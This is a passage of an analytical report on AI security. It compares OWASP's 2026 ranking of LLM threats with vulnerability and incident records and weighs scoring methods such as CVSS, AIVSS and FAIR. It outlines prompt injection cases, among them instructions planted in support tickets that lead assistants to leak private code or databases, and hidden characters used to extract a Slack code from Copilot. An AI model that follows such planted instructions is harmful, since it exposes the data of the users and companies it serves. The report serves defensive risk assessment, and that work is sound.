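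MITRE set up its sharing scheme to learn about cases that companies won't discuss in public. Organisations report incidents confidentially, and MITRE passes anonymised information to other participants. This can help the participants defend themselves, but outsiders can't count or check the reports. Similarly, the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI provide for incident reports to the authorities, but don't require the authorities to publish them.

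### Flaws in open-source software

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". They found 295 advisories and counted the CWE weaknesses in them. Code injection (CWE-94) was the most common, with 24 occurrences. In code injection, an attacker's input becomes part of a program that the system runs. Command injection (CWE-77) and unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) followed with 22 each. In unsafe deserialisation, a program rebuilds stored data without proper checks, so a crafted file may be able to run an attacker's code.

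The lead is small and depends on how finely CWE divides weaknesses. The advisories contained 99 different weaknesses, and the most common appeared in only about 8% of the advisories. CWE lists operating system command injection (CWE-78), which occurred 19 times, separately from the other kind of command injection. The two combined would probably rank first.

Shifat and colleagues found no coding weakness peculiar to language models. This finding is useful to developers because it means ordinary code review can catch many of the flaws in AI software, but it is weaker evidence that language models create no new kinds of flaw. CWE mostly lists weaknesses in conventional software, and people who file a new kind of flaw may give it the closest existing label, as they did with EchoLeak. The advisories also have no field for whether a language model was involved. The researchers checked the affected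 software by hand and found that 35 of the 295 advisories concerned packages whose main purpose had nothing to do with language models.

They then drew a random sample of 100 from the other 260 advisories and sorted them by the categories of OWASP's 2025 list, allowing more than one category per advisory. Supply chain came first with 44, followed by excessive agency with 20 and prompt injection with 18. Sensitive information disclosure and unbounded consumption had 17 each. Misinformation and system prompt leakage had none. Two researchers labelled every advisory independently, and their agreement was good even before they discussed their differences.

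The supply chain figure is high partly because a GitHub advisory usually concerns a package that other developers build into their products, so almost any serious flaw in it is a supply chain problem for somebody. The combinations of threats are more informative. Prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency occurred together in seven advisories. In one of these, an attacker's prompt influenced what the model sent to a tool, the software didn't check that output, and the tool could run it. As with the OpenClaw attack, a developer could have stopped this attack at a later step.

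### Flaws that need a model's output

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, looked for flaws that an attacker can exploit only when a language model is involved. They began with 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, and searched the NVD, GitHub's database and Open Source Vulnerabilities. The searches returned 3,790 records, but only 2,888 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, so adding up the databases' totals would have overstated the number of flaws by almost a third.

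Five researchers then reviewed the records. They judged 2,772 flaws to be unrelated to language models. Another 75 were in language-model systems but could be exploited without involving the model, and only 41 required the model's involvement. For example, a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library let a crafted model file run an attacker's code as soon as someone loaded it, before any model generated text. Exploiting a flaw in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for language-model applications, did involve the model. The software ran database queries written by the model without restricting them, so an attacker could get the model to write a query that created files.

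Injection and execution weaknesses made up 65.9% of the 41 flaws involving a model. In 20 of them, the software ran code or an expression that the model had generated. Conventional flaws were more varied and included many cases of path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder. The model-related flaws were more severe on average than the conventional ones, with 51.2% rated critical.

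Ma and colleagues give inconsistent figures for that difference. The share of critical cases is 30.3 percentage points higher than in conventional software according to their abstract, but 35.1 points higher according to their results section. For other flaws in language-model systems, the gap is 15.5 points in the abstract and 28.8 in the results. Both versions show a large difference, but the sample is so small that a single case can change the share by more than two points. Flaws that let an attacker run code also tend to get high scores in ordinary software, so a comparison with those alone would better show whether the model's involvement makes a flaw worse.

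The 41 flaws are 1.4% of the 2,888, and in an earlier dataset that Ma and colleagues mention, 11 of 1,229 flaws needed a model. These shares don't show that attacks through models are rare, because Huntr's components include much general machine-learning software, the reviewers left out unclear cases, and commercial assistants such as Copilot were not in the sample.

### Incidents in the news

In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) sorted 133 AI Incident Database records of incidents reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025 into nine categories. He counted 81 cases of misuse, 36 of unreliable output and seven involving the supply chain. He does not break down the remaining nine, which must belong to the other six categories.

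"Misuse" here includes prompt injection and attempts to get past a chatbot's safeguards, but also deepfakes and disinformation, which are not attacks on a deployed system. Huwyler doesn't show how many of the 81 cases were of this second kind, so a company can't use the figure to estimate the danger to its own assistant.

Huwyler's paper is also inconsistent. The methods section describes 133 incidents from 2019 to 2025 and lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most prevalent failures. The results section covers less than six months of 2025, ranks misuse first and explains why there were so few cases of bias. The results are the better guide because they include numbers, but Huwyler doesn't report that a second reader checked how the incidents were sorted, so even the results deserve some caution.

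### What is the commonest threat?

The three studies give four answers, because Shifat and colleagues counted their advisories in two ways.

| What the researchers counted | Commonest category | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Coding weaknesses in GitHub advisories (Shifat and colleagues) | Code injection | 24 occurrences in 295 advisories |
| OWASP categories in a sample of those advisories (Shifat and colleagues) | Supply chain | 44 of 100 |
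| Ways in which a model takes part in a flaw (Ma and colleagues) | Software runs code or expressions that the model generated | 20 of 41 |
| Records in the AI Incident Database (Huwyler) | Misuse, including deepfakes | 81 of 133 |

These answers do not contradict each other. Suppose a toolkit runs whatever code a model writes, and criminals use this flaw to break into 50 companies. The CVE list would have one record of the flaw, and the AI Incident Database might have one record of a break-in if a newspaper reported it. Fifty widely reported deepfake frauds could add 50 records to the incident database and none to the CVE list.

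A threat that is common in one source can be absent from another. Unreliable output accounted for 27% of Huwyler's records, but no advisory in the sample from GitHub fell under misinformation. When a collection combines both kinds of source, as OWASP's 7,714 records do, the ranking of threats depends partly on how many records each source contributed.

Records within one database can also cover very different numbers of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But a few of the 2025 records summarised many cases, and one drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users, so the estimated number of conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Much of that increase came from organisations' disclosures, so it is weak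 evidence that chatbots had become more dangerous.

### Why a count is not a rate

To judge how dangerous a kind of system is, a company needs to know how often harm occurs for a given amount of use. The number of recorded incidents combines this with two other things, which Mengesha and colleagues separate. In simplified form:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per unit of use × share of harms recorded

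The number of recorded incidents can rise even as each system becomes less likely to fail. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a mail assistant, 2% of the assistants leak data in a year, and one leak in ten reaches a public database. The database gains two records. The next year, 10,000 companies use one, 1% of the assistants leak, and one leak in five reaches the database. It gains 20 records, ten times as many as the year before, although each assistant is half as likely to leak.

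Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because for most AI systems outsiders know neither how much they are used nor what share of their harms is recorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links more of them to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. But OpenAI's products have a very large number of users, and the databases rely on media coverage, which gives too much weight to large companies in the English-speaking world. A small supplier with no recorded incidents could easily have a worse product.

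Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing trends instead of totals. An analyst first defines the harm, the people or systems at risk and the period, then estimates how much both harm and use have changed. If harm has grown faster than use, the system has become more dangerous per unit of use. The analyst doesn't need to know what share of harms is recorded, as long as that share stays the same. When experts' plausible estimates differ by more than a factor of 100, the researchers recommend giving no answer.

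That share rarely stays the same, however. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares use with an index of incidents built from several sources, including cases disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic. These disclosures include harms that the companies prevented, and the number of cases can rise because the companies have become better at detecting abuse. News coverage has two opposite biases. Greater public interest in AI produces more reports, but journalists may lose interest in individual failures as they become routine. The paper reports a decline in its "usage-to-incidents ratio", apparently meaning fewer incidents for each unit of use. It also suggests that growing underreporting is probably the stronger of the two biases in the news data. Underreporting could produce such a decline even if the systems had become no safer.

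Public databases contain only what somebody reported or submitted, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems. For example, if a company knows that its assistant summarised four million e-mails last year and that two of them caused confirmed leaks, it can calculate a rate of one known leak per two million e-mails. It can compare that rate with next year's if it looks for leaks equally hard in both years.

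## When experts and incident records disagree, which should be believed?

Which to believe depends on the threat. The experts have the better case on prompt injection, because public records miss or mislabel many of these attacks. The records are good evidence that misinformation often does harm, but weaker evidence that it is a bigger security threat than the experts who voted thought. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the records measure what has caused harm.

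### Why do so few records mention prompt injection?

OWASP attributes the low public count of successful prompt injection attacks to the defence effect: security teams work hard to block these attacks, so few succeed and reach public databases. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP as saying that the count "understates the risk that mature teams already spend real money holding off".

This argument is strongest if companies use the list to decide where to focus their effort, because the danger without defences matters more for that decision than the number of attacks that get through. Suppose attackers send a million malicious e-mails to AI assistants in a year, and defences stop all but one in 10,000, so 100 attacks succeed. If companies relaxed their defences because that number was low, and one attack in 100 then succeeded, there would be 10,000 successful attacks.

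There is also a technical reason to expect that danger to be high. A program can use a parameterised query to send a database commands and data separately. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that language models have no equivalent, so countermeasures can only make attacks less likely to succeed.

The count could also be low because few criminals attempted prompt injection, so Invicti is too confident in writing that low counts "mean the defenses are working". The same article describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended route. If the records show few attacks by that route too, strong defences can't be the reason. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. His remark is consistent with defences keeping the count low only if most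 of the protection comes from controls outside the model, such as limited permissions.

The defence effect could explain a low count for almost any threat. Web developers have long had standard ways of handling untrusted output, so if records of improper output handling are rare, strong defences might also be the reason. Yet OWASP put that entry last, and the trade reports don't mention a defence effect for it. OWASP needs independent evidence that the effect is large for prompt injection in particular.

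There are at least three other possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Many attempts but few successes, with more successes where defences are weak | Attempts that providers blocked, and success rates with defences on and off |
| Providers fix flaws in hosted services without publishing them | Many valid private reports but few public records | Bug bounty reports, compared with the CVE numbers that followed |
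| Classifiers file injections under their consequences | Many injections among the records of disclosure or excessive agency | A second reading of the records that allows several categories for each |
| Few criminals try | Few attempts, even against badly defended systems | Attacks on decoy systems that defenders set up to attract them |

Misfiling is the easiest explanation to check, and some evidence already supports it. Prompt injection ranked third when Shifat and colleagues let each GitHub advisory fall under several categories, but no higher than eleventh in OWASP's records. The two collections differ in other ways, so misfiling may not account for the whole gap. Still, prompt injection is not rare in every public source.

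NTTデータ先端技術 quotes an example from OWASP's prompt injection entry that shows how misfiling could happen. An attacker plants text in an issue tracker, feedback form or support ticket, and the victim's assistant reads it and uses the victim's permissions to copy out private code or a whole database. A classifier could easily file this under sensitive information disclosure. DCOD illustrates excessive agency with a case in which an assistant in the coding tool Cursor leaked complete databases held with the hosting service Supabase, because the assistant was working through an unrestricted administrator's account. A person sorting these cases by hand would have three reasonable categories to choose from: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency.

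Unpublished flaws are harder to count. DCOD also reports that researchers used invisible characters in shared documents to extract a login code for the messaging service Slack from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The public may never hear of a flaw like this if the provider fixes it on its own servers. Bug bounty reports would show how many such flaws outsiders find when paid to look, but not how many of those flaws criminals use.

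There is less direct evidence for the defence effect. Help Net Security, Invicti and Infosecurity Magazine repeat OWASP's explanation, but none of them counts blocked attempts or compares well-defended applications with poorly defended ones. Even a count of blocked attempts would need careful interpretation, because filters also block security testers and harmless messages that look suspicious.

Attack success rates from laboratory tests show how often an attack works when someone tries it, but not how often anyone tries. They also depend on how many tries the tester allows. If each malicious e-mail has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A persistent attacker may therefore usually beat a product advertised as having a 1% attack success rate.

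Official reporting may eventually help. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team when someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability. But Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* that the law covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. If an agent leaks files because its owner gave it too much access, the manufacturer may have nothing to report.

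A company can measure how well the defences on its own assistant work by sending 500 test e-mails with planted instructions to a copy of the system that contains only dummy files. If 60 of them cause a leak with the defences off and three do with them on, the defences are preventing most of the leaks, and the lack of real incidents is no reason to remove them. If only three cause a leak either way, the company can probably spend its money better elsewhere.

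### Is misinformation a security threat?

Misinformation ranked far higher in the incident records than in the vote, and Invicti calls this the widest disagreement on the list. It thinks OWASP should probably have moved the entry up by more than two places.

One objection is that misinformation is a quality fault. If a tax office's chatbot gives the wrong filing deadline, nobody has broken into anything, and the people who maintain its documents are probably the ones who must correct the error. NIST's taxonomy excludes such failures for this reason.

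OWASP replies that an agent can turn a wrong answer into a wrong action. Invicti gives the example of a developer's AI assistant that checks a company's code for faults. The assistant invents a vulnerability and files an urgent report, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. If the assistant could also change the running system, it might try to fix code that was already working. Help Net Security quotes the project leaders as calling misinformation a "system-level failure" that can lead to security incidents as well as financial loss.

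This argument is strong for the agent with access to the running system, although excessive agency would also cover much of that case. It is weaker for a chatbot that only answers questions. Eric notes that a summarising tool can do damage by inventing a passage even if it has no permissions, because the harm occurs when a person or another program relies on the passage. Restricting the tool's permissions would therefore not help, and the remedy is to check its output.

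Attackers can also exploit a model's unintended errors. If a coding assistant keeps recommending a software package that does not exist, somebody could publish a malicious package under that name and wait for developers to install it. Whether misinformation is a security threat therefore depends on what happens to the output. A company could reasonably give its security team the cases in which false output triggers an action or helps an attacker, and leave the rest to the people responsible for the product's accuracy.

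We can't tell from the records whether the voters were wrong, because misinformation's high rank depends on which databases OWASP used. Vulnerability databases rarely cover false answers, so nearly all of OWASP's misinformation records probably came from the database of AI harms. Invicti mentions only the vulnerability databases, which makes the result look more like a finding about security flaws than it is.

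A rough calculation shows how much the mixture matters. Suppose that 27% of the harm records concern misinformation and 17% of the vulnerability records concern sensitive information disclosure, as in the samples that Huwyler and Shifat and colleagues studied, and that neither category appears in the other source. If the harm database supplies a share *h* of all the records, misinformation overtakes disclosure when:

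0.27 × *h* > 0.17 × (1 − *h*)

Misinformation ranks above disclosure only once the harm database supplies about 39% of the records. OWASP could therefore move misinformation up or down this ranking by adding or removing news stories, without any change in how often models are wrong.

The trade reports also do not show how many of the misinformation records involved an agent. Invicti quotes OWASP as claiming that the record supports its argument about wrong actions, but OWASP's wording covers any output that "drives a decision or a tool call", which would include a person who believes a chatbot and makes a bad decision. Most of the records may therefore describe people who trusted false answers, which would support the older view of misinformation as a problem of excessive trust. To support the newer argument, OWASP would have to count the cases where a program acted on an answer before anyone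 checked it.

### What do the voters stand to gain?

Rock Lambros, who led the 2026 edition of the list with Wilson, also works for a security company. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI*, he is director of AI standards and governance at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. In OWASP's press release, Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury says the rise of excessive agency "tells enterprises where to start".

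That doesn't show that anybody distorted the vote, and the records also supported the rise of excessive agency. The companies also have different interests. One that sells a filter for malicious prompts benefits when prompt injection ranks high, and one that controls agents' permissions benefits when excessive agency does, so their biases may partly cancel out.

They are less likely to cancel out for threats that hardly any of the voters' products address. A filter for malicious instructions cannot detect when a chatbot quotes the wrong refund policy. Voters who work on such filters might give misinformation little thought, out of self-interest or because it isn't their job. The defence effect is also a convenient theory for anyone who sells defences, because under it a shortage of attacks is a sign that the defences work.

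Companies also use the finished list in their marketing. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) is an article for the internet company Akamai that also promotes its firewall for AI. Meiri writes that hidden context exposure has risen in prominence. OWASP did widen that entry, but it fell from seventh place to eighth. The project itself offers a directory of AI security products alongside the ranking. Buyers can use both, but a threat's high rank is not evidence that a product in the directory stops it.

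OWASP could address much of this suspicion by publishing the votes by type of employer. If people at banks and hospitals ranked the threats in the same order as people at security companies, the sellers' interests would make little difference to the ranking.

### The dissent on excessive agency

Experts can also disagree about a threat even when both the vote and the records support its rank. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize told ReversingLabs that the cure for excessive agency is more agency, "pointed at the right thing". He fears that restricted agents will be less able to repair their own faults.

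Maccherone accepts in principle OWASP's advice to limit the damage that a deceived model can do, but he worries that security staff will respond by adding approval steps and rules before every action. Reviewers can inspect ordinary software before its release because its code stays the same, but an agent works out its behaviour afresh each time it runs, so they cannot approve that behaviour in advance. He would rather have systems that detect a failure quickly, trace its cause and adapt to prevent it from happening again.

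The case for restricting an agent's access holds even if no one can predict the agent's behaviour. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that makes login software, told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not. If an agent's credentials let it read only one customer's record, it cannot read the others, even if an attacker deceives it. Hayes also wants credentials that expire quickly and that the owner can revoke. Pete Pickerill of Liquibase adds that something other than the model must check the work of agents on live systems.

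Wilson's recommendations, which Constantin summarises, follow the same approach. He would give agents read-only tools where possible, run each request with the permissions of the user who made it, and place a checkpoint between the model and other systems. He would also have a person approve any action that is hard to reverse.

Maccherone is persuasive about the problems with approval steps. An employee who has to approve 200 actions a day will soon stop reading them, and an agent that must wait for permission to fix a fault leaves the fault open for longer. But his alternative works only if the damage is reversible. In the Supabase case, an agent that detected the failure a minute later could have changed the passwords but not recovered the data. A company could let a repair agent freely change code and undo its own mistakes in a test copy. It could also keep the agent away from customer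 data and require approval before its changes go live. The agent could still find and fix faults, which is the ability Maccherone wants to protect.

### Better ways to ask experts

A ranking vote cannot record an argument like Maccherone's. At most, one ballot would rank excessive agency lower, and the people counting the votes would not know why.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, collects reasons as well as judgements. The organisers choose a panel, question its members separately, then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. Each member can revise their answer before the next round. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a well-known colleague, and the organisers can see whether an argument changed anyone's mind.

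The organisers still choose the panel, and a panel made up mostly of people who sell security products would have the same interests as before. Members may also move towards the average because they are tired or do not want to stand out. Agreement in the last round therefore does not prove that the panel is right.

The questions a panel is asked matter as much as the procedure. Someone who ranks prompt injection first might mean that it happens often, that it does great harm when it happens, or that it would do great harm if companies stopped defending against it. A panel could answer these three questions separately for each threat. If its members thought successful injections were rare but would become common without defences, their view would match both the low count and OWASP's explanation, so the vote and the records would not disagree. If they thought successful injections were already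 common, the organisers would know that the experts believed the records missed most of them.

Organisers can also test how good the experts are. A calibrated survey includes questions whose answers will become known, and it asks for probabilities. For example, the organisers could ask how likely it is that more than 25 of 500 planted e-mails will make a particular assistant reveal a marked file, and then run the test. A simple way to mark the answers is the Brier score, which for one question is:

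score = (probability given − outcome)²

An expert's forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An expert who gives 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25, so an expert who averages above 0.25 over many questions is less useful than that person. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a related method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

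An expert who predicts laboratory results well may still misjudge what criminals will do, so some of the questions should be about attacks outside the laboratory. OWASP could ask its voters how many of the next 100 published flaws in agent software will involve prompt injection, then have several people read those records and count the ones that do. OWASP would then know which voters to listen to the next time the vote and the records disagree.

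## How is a threat scored for one particular system?

A team can score a threat's severity by answering fixed questions about the flaw and the system, or it can estimate how much money the threat is likely to cost. The team needs to do one of these even if OWASP's ranking is right, because a general ranking cannot show how much harm a threat could do in one company's system.

Suppose a museum has a chatbot that answers visitors' questions from its public web pages. An attacker might use prompt injection to make it write a rude poem. If the same technique works on an agent that pays a company's invoices, the attacker can steal money.

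A company can also change its own priorities by redesigning its system. Help Net Security quotes the OWASP list's leaders as advising developers to build the system so that when someone fools the model, "nothing important breaks". After such a redesign, prompt injection would still be first on the list, but it would no longer be that company's most urgent problem.

### How CVSS produces a number

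The latest version of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is 4.0, but many people still use 3.1. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), for example, uses 3.1 to allow comparison with earlier research, because researchers and databases have not fully adopted 4.0. Version 3.1 is also easier to follow because it has a simple formula.

For a base score in version 3.1, the scorer answers eight questions. Four are about how difficult the attack is: how close the attacker has to get (anywhere on the internet, or at the machine itself), whether the attack needs special conditions, what kind of account it needs, and whether a victim has to do something. In the next three, the scorer rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each as none, low or high. The last is whether the harm spreads beyond the faulty component.

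Each answer has a fixed weight. If the harm stays within the component, the formula is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

exploitability = 8.22 × closeness × conditions × account × victim's action

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

A flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit (0.85) without special conditions (0.77), an account (0.85) or any action by the victim (0.85) has an exploitability of 3.9. If the only harm is a high loss of confidentiality (0.56), its impact is 3.6 and its score is 7.5, which is "high". If the harm also spreads to other components and there is a low loss of integrity, a slightly different formula gives 9.3, which is "critical". Public databases list both scores for EchoLeak, and two scorers could have produced them by disagreeing on only two of the eight questions.

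Version 4.0 has eleven questions and separates harm to the vulnerable system from harm to other systems. Experts compared groups of possible answers, and the score comes from a table based on their judgements rather than from a comparable formula. Both versions let a company adjust the base score to its own circumstances, but public databases usually show only the base score.

### Where CVSS fits AI badly

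CVSS has no good way to record that an attack works only some of the time. The closest it comes is asking whether the attack needs special conditions, which a scorer can only answer yes or no. If a scorer answered yes for an unreliable prompt injection, the example's score would fall from 7.5 to 5.9, whether the attack worked 1% of the time or 60%.

A repair team is normally expected to install the supplier's fix quickly when a flaw scores high. No fix fully prevents prompt injection, so the team can only limit the damage. A team that measures its progress by the number of high-scoring flaws it closes may never be able to count prompt injection as closed.

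The harm also depends on the tools a customer connects. A supplier might give a flaw in its assistant a low score because the assistant can only read public documents. If a customer then connects the assistant to a payment system, the published score is far too low for that customer.

Some attacks do not fit any of the three kinds of harm. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) point out in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* that getting past a chatbot's ethical restrictions may cause neither a data breach nor an outage. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) adds that CVSS does not suit systems that learn and depend on data.

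Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested CVSS and three other rating schemes on 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types. Three AI systems rated each attack, and the researchers averaged the ratings and checked the reasoning. The results varied very little from one attack to another, which suggests that the schemes are poor at distinguishing these attacks. But averaging three ratings reduces variation, and the AI systems may have tended to give similar answers. The attacks also came mostly from research papers rather than particular products, so there was little information about tools and permissions to distinguish them.

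Industry groups are working on alternatives. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft from the Frontier Model Forum, a group founded by four AI companies. The draft rates each way around a model's safeguards by what an attacker gains from it and how easy it is to find and use. The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet.

### OWASP's scoring system for agents

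OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March 2026. The formula is:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The CVSS score must come from version 4.0. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that the attack works, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. These grades resemble the maturity levels in ATLAS. OWASP sets 1 and 0.97 close together because many attacks on agents consist of ordinary language, which other attackers can copy without technical work. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong protection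 that the company has tested.

Each of the ten factors gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. For example, suppose a company has two assistants that use the same model, and the same planted e-mail can fool both. One reads the finance department's mail and pays invoices without approval. The other summarises mail sent to a public enquiries desk and has no tools.

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if | Paying agent | Summariser |
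|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | It acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 | 0 |
| Tools | It has read-only tools or none | It has broad, powerful tools | 1 | 0 |
| Language | It takes only structured input | Ordinary language directly drives its actions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Many outside signals drive its decisions | 1 | 0.5 |
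| Non-determinism | The same input always gives the same result | Results vary widely, with weak controls | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | Logs fully explain its actions | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It remembers things between sessions | 1 | 0 |
| Identity | It has one fixed account | It can take on other roles as it runs | 0.5 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It works in a complex group of agents | 0.5 | 0 |
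| Self-modification | Its set-up is fixed | It can change its tools or write and run code | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | | **7.5** | **2.5** |

The CVSS scores also differ, because the planted e-mail can do more harm through the paying agent. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of an agent payment protocol, gives 8.3 to an attack that corrupts what an agent reads before a payment is signed. That seems a fair score for the paying agent. The summariser gets 5.3 if the attack is rated as equally difficult but causes only a low loss of integrity in the summary.

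If someone has demonstrated the attack and neither assistant has any protection, the results are:

paying agent: 8.3 + (1.7 × 0.75 × 0.97) = 9.5, critical

summariser: 5.3 + (4.7 × 0.25 × 0.97) = 6.4, medium

This order is sensible, but the ten factors add only 0.1 points to the gap between the assistants, which is 3.0 on CVSS and 3.1 on AIVSS. The uplift fills part of the distance between the CVSS score and 10, so a flaw with a high CVSS score has little room to rise, however powerful the agent. If the scorer had given both assistants a CVSS score of 8.3 because they share the same flaw, the summariser would have got 8.7 on AIVSS. A lack of tools can keep the uplift small but can't bring the AIVSS score below the CVSS score, so the scorer has to take the system's limits into account when answering the CVSS questions.

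Strong protection, by contrast, can reduce the score too much. Its 0.67 multiplier would lower the paying agent's score from 9.5 to 6.4, the same as the unprotected summariser's. A flaw that scored 10 would drop to 6.7, so no flaw with strong protection can rank above medium, even in an agent that controls a city's water supply. OWASP calls the multiplier provisional and plans to adjust it using data from real deployments.

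The factors matter most when the CVSS score is low, where they can produce odd results. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The assistant has no tools and the harm is low, so its CVSS score is 2.1, but its AIVSS score is 7.1, or "high". OWASP says an increase this large shows that the danger comes mainly from how a company has deployed the agent, and recommends measures such as restricting the agent's tools, even though the assistant in this example has none.

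All ten of OWASP's examples are rated high or critical, though their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4. Seven are critical, and OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equal, so a company with such results would still have to decide which of the seven to deal with first.

Scores from different versions are not comparable either, so anyone who reports an AIVSS score should name the version. Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score with the sum of the factors, so a low sum could bring the result below the CVSS score. *Beyond the Mandate* used that version in August 2026, five months after 0.8 came out. In one of its calculations, a CVSS score of 8.9 becomes an AIVSS score of 6.3, which implies a factor sum of 4. With the same inputs, version 0.8 would give 9.3.

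### Estimating the loss in money

The Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) method estimates how often a loss will happen and how large it will be. This helps a finance director judge whether preventing an attack is worth €10,000 or €1 million, which a flaw's score of 9.5 doesn't show.

Huwyler, whose incident count appeared earlier, proposes this approach for AI. The team examines the system, chooses the relevant threats and turns each into a concrete scenario, such as an outsider using prompt injection to make the agent pay a false invoice. It then uses expert judgement and past data to estimate ranges for each scenario's frequency and loss. Huwyler divides losses into confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal costs and reputation, so that the team remembers to include fines and lost customers as well as stolen money. The team counts protective measures as reductions in the frequency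 or size of losses.

He gives no worked figures, so these numbers are invented. Suppose experts expect the paying agent to suffer a successful fraud once every five years on average. They are 90% sure that a fraud would cost between €10,000 and €1 million, with €100,000 as the middle estimate. Multiplying the yearly frequency by the middle estimate gives 0.2 × €100,000, or €20,000 a year.

A Monte Carlo simulation uses the whole range instead. A computer randomly draws the number of frauds in an imaginary year, draws a cost for each from the range, and adds up the costs. It repeats the process many thousands of times. The table shows roughly what the results would be if the costs followed a lognormal distribution, in which most losses are fairly small and a few are very large.

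| | Paying agent | Paying agent with human approval | Summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average frequency of a loss | Once in 5 years | Once in 20 years | Once in 5 years |
| 90% range for one loss | €10,000 to €1 million | €10,000 to €1 million | €500 to €50,000 |
| Average loss per year | €53,000 | €13,000 | €2,700 |
| Share of years with no loss | 82% | 95% | 82% |
| Loss exceeded in one year in 20 | €260,000 | €0 | €13,000 |

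The average for the paying agent is more than twice the €20,000 calculated from single values, because a few very expensive frauds raise it. The table also shows that human approval saves about €40,000 a year on average, so the company should pay for it if it costs less than that. An AIVSS score can't be used to compare what a protective measure costs with what it saves.

The last row shows a danger in Huwyler's advice on reserves. He suggests reserving enough money to cover a level such as the 95% "value at risk", the amount that losses stay within in 95% of years. With human approval, that amount is zero because slightly more than 95% of years have no fraud, but in one year in 100 the loss would still exceed about €330,000. A company that couldn't survive such a loss should also consider losses too rare for the 95% figure to reflect.

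The main difficulty is making the estimates. Public incident records do not show how often attacks succeed for a given amount of use, so the team has to rely on its own logs, tests and experts. If the experts can't say whether a fraud will happen once in two years or once in 50, the average loss could differ by a factor of 25. The simulation should then draw the frequency from a range too. Unlike a score of 9.5, this at least shows the director how uncertain the estimate is.

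The method also counts only the company's own losses. If an assistant leaks a customer's medical letters, the customer may suffer far more than the company pays in compensation. Huwyler notes that severity under the EU's AI Act is based on harm to society, not on a company's own exposure. A company that ranked threats by expected cost alone could neglect the ones that mostly hurt other people.

### CORTEX

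*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures from more than 1,200 recorded incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. A scorer multiplies the likelihood of a failure by its impact, using a curve that gives extra weight to severe outcomes. The scorer then adjusts the result for the setting, the relevant regulations, technical exposure, the deployment and any risk that remains after protective measures. Statistical methods, including a Monte Carlo simulation, estimate how much the score might vary and how bad the rare cases could be.

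The last step addresses a fair complaint by Muhammad and colleagues that other methods give a fixed score to systems whose behaviour changes. But the score also combines danger with legal obligations, so it can rise because a law regulates the system more strictly, and the security team may not be the right people to respond to that. A company that uses CORTEX should therefore keep the separate parts of the score as well as the total.

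### Do scorers agree, and do the scores predict attacks?

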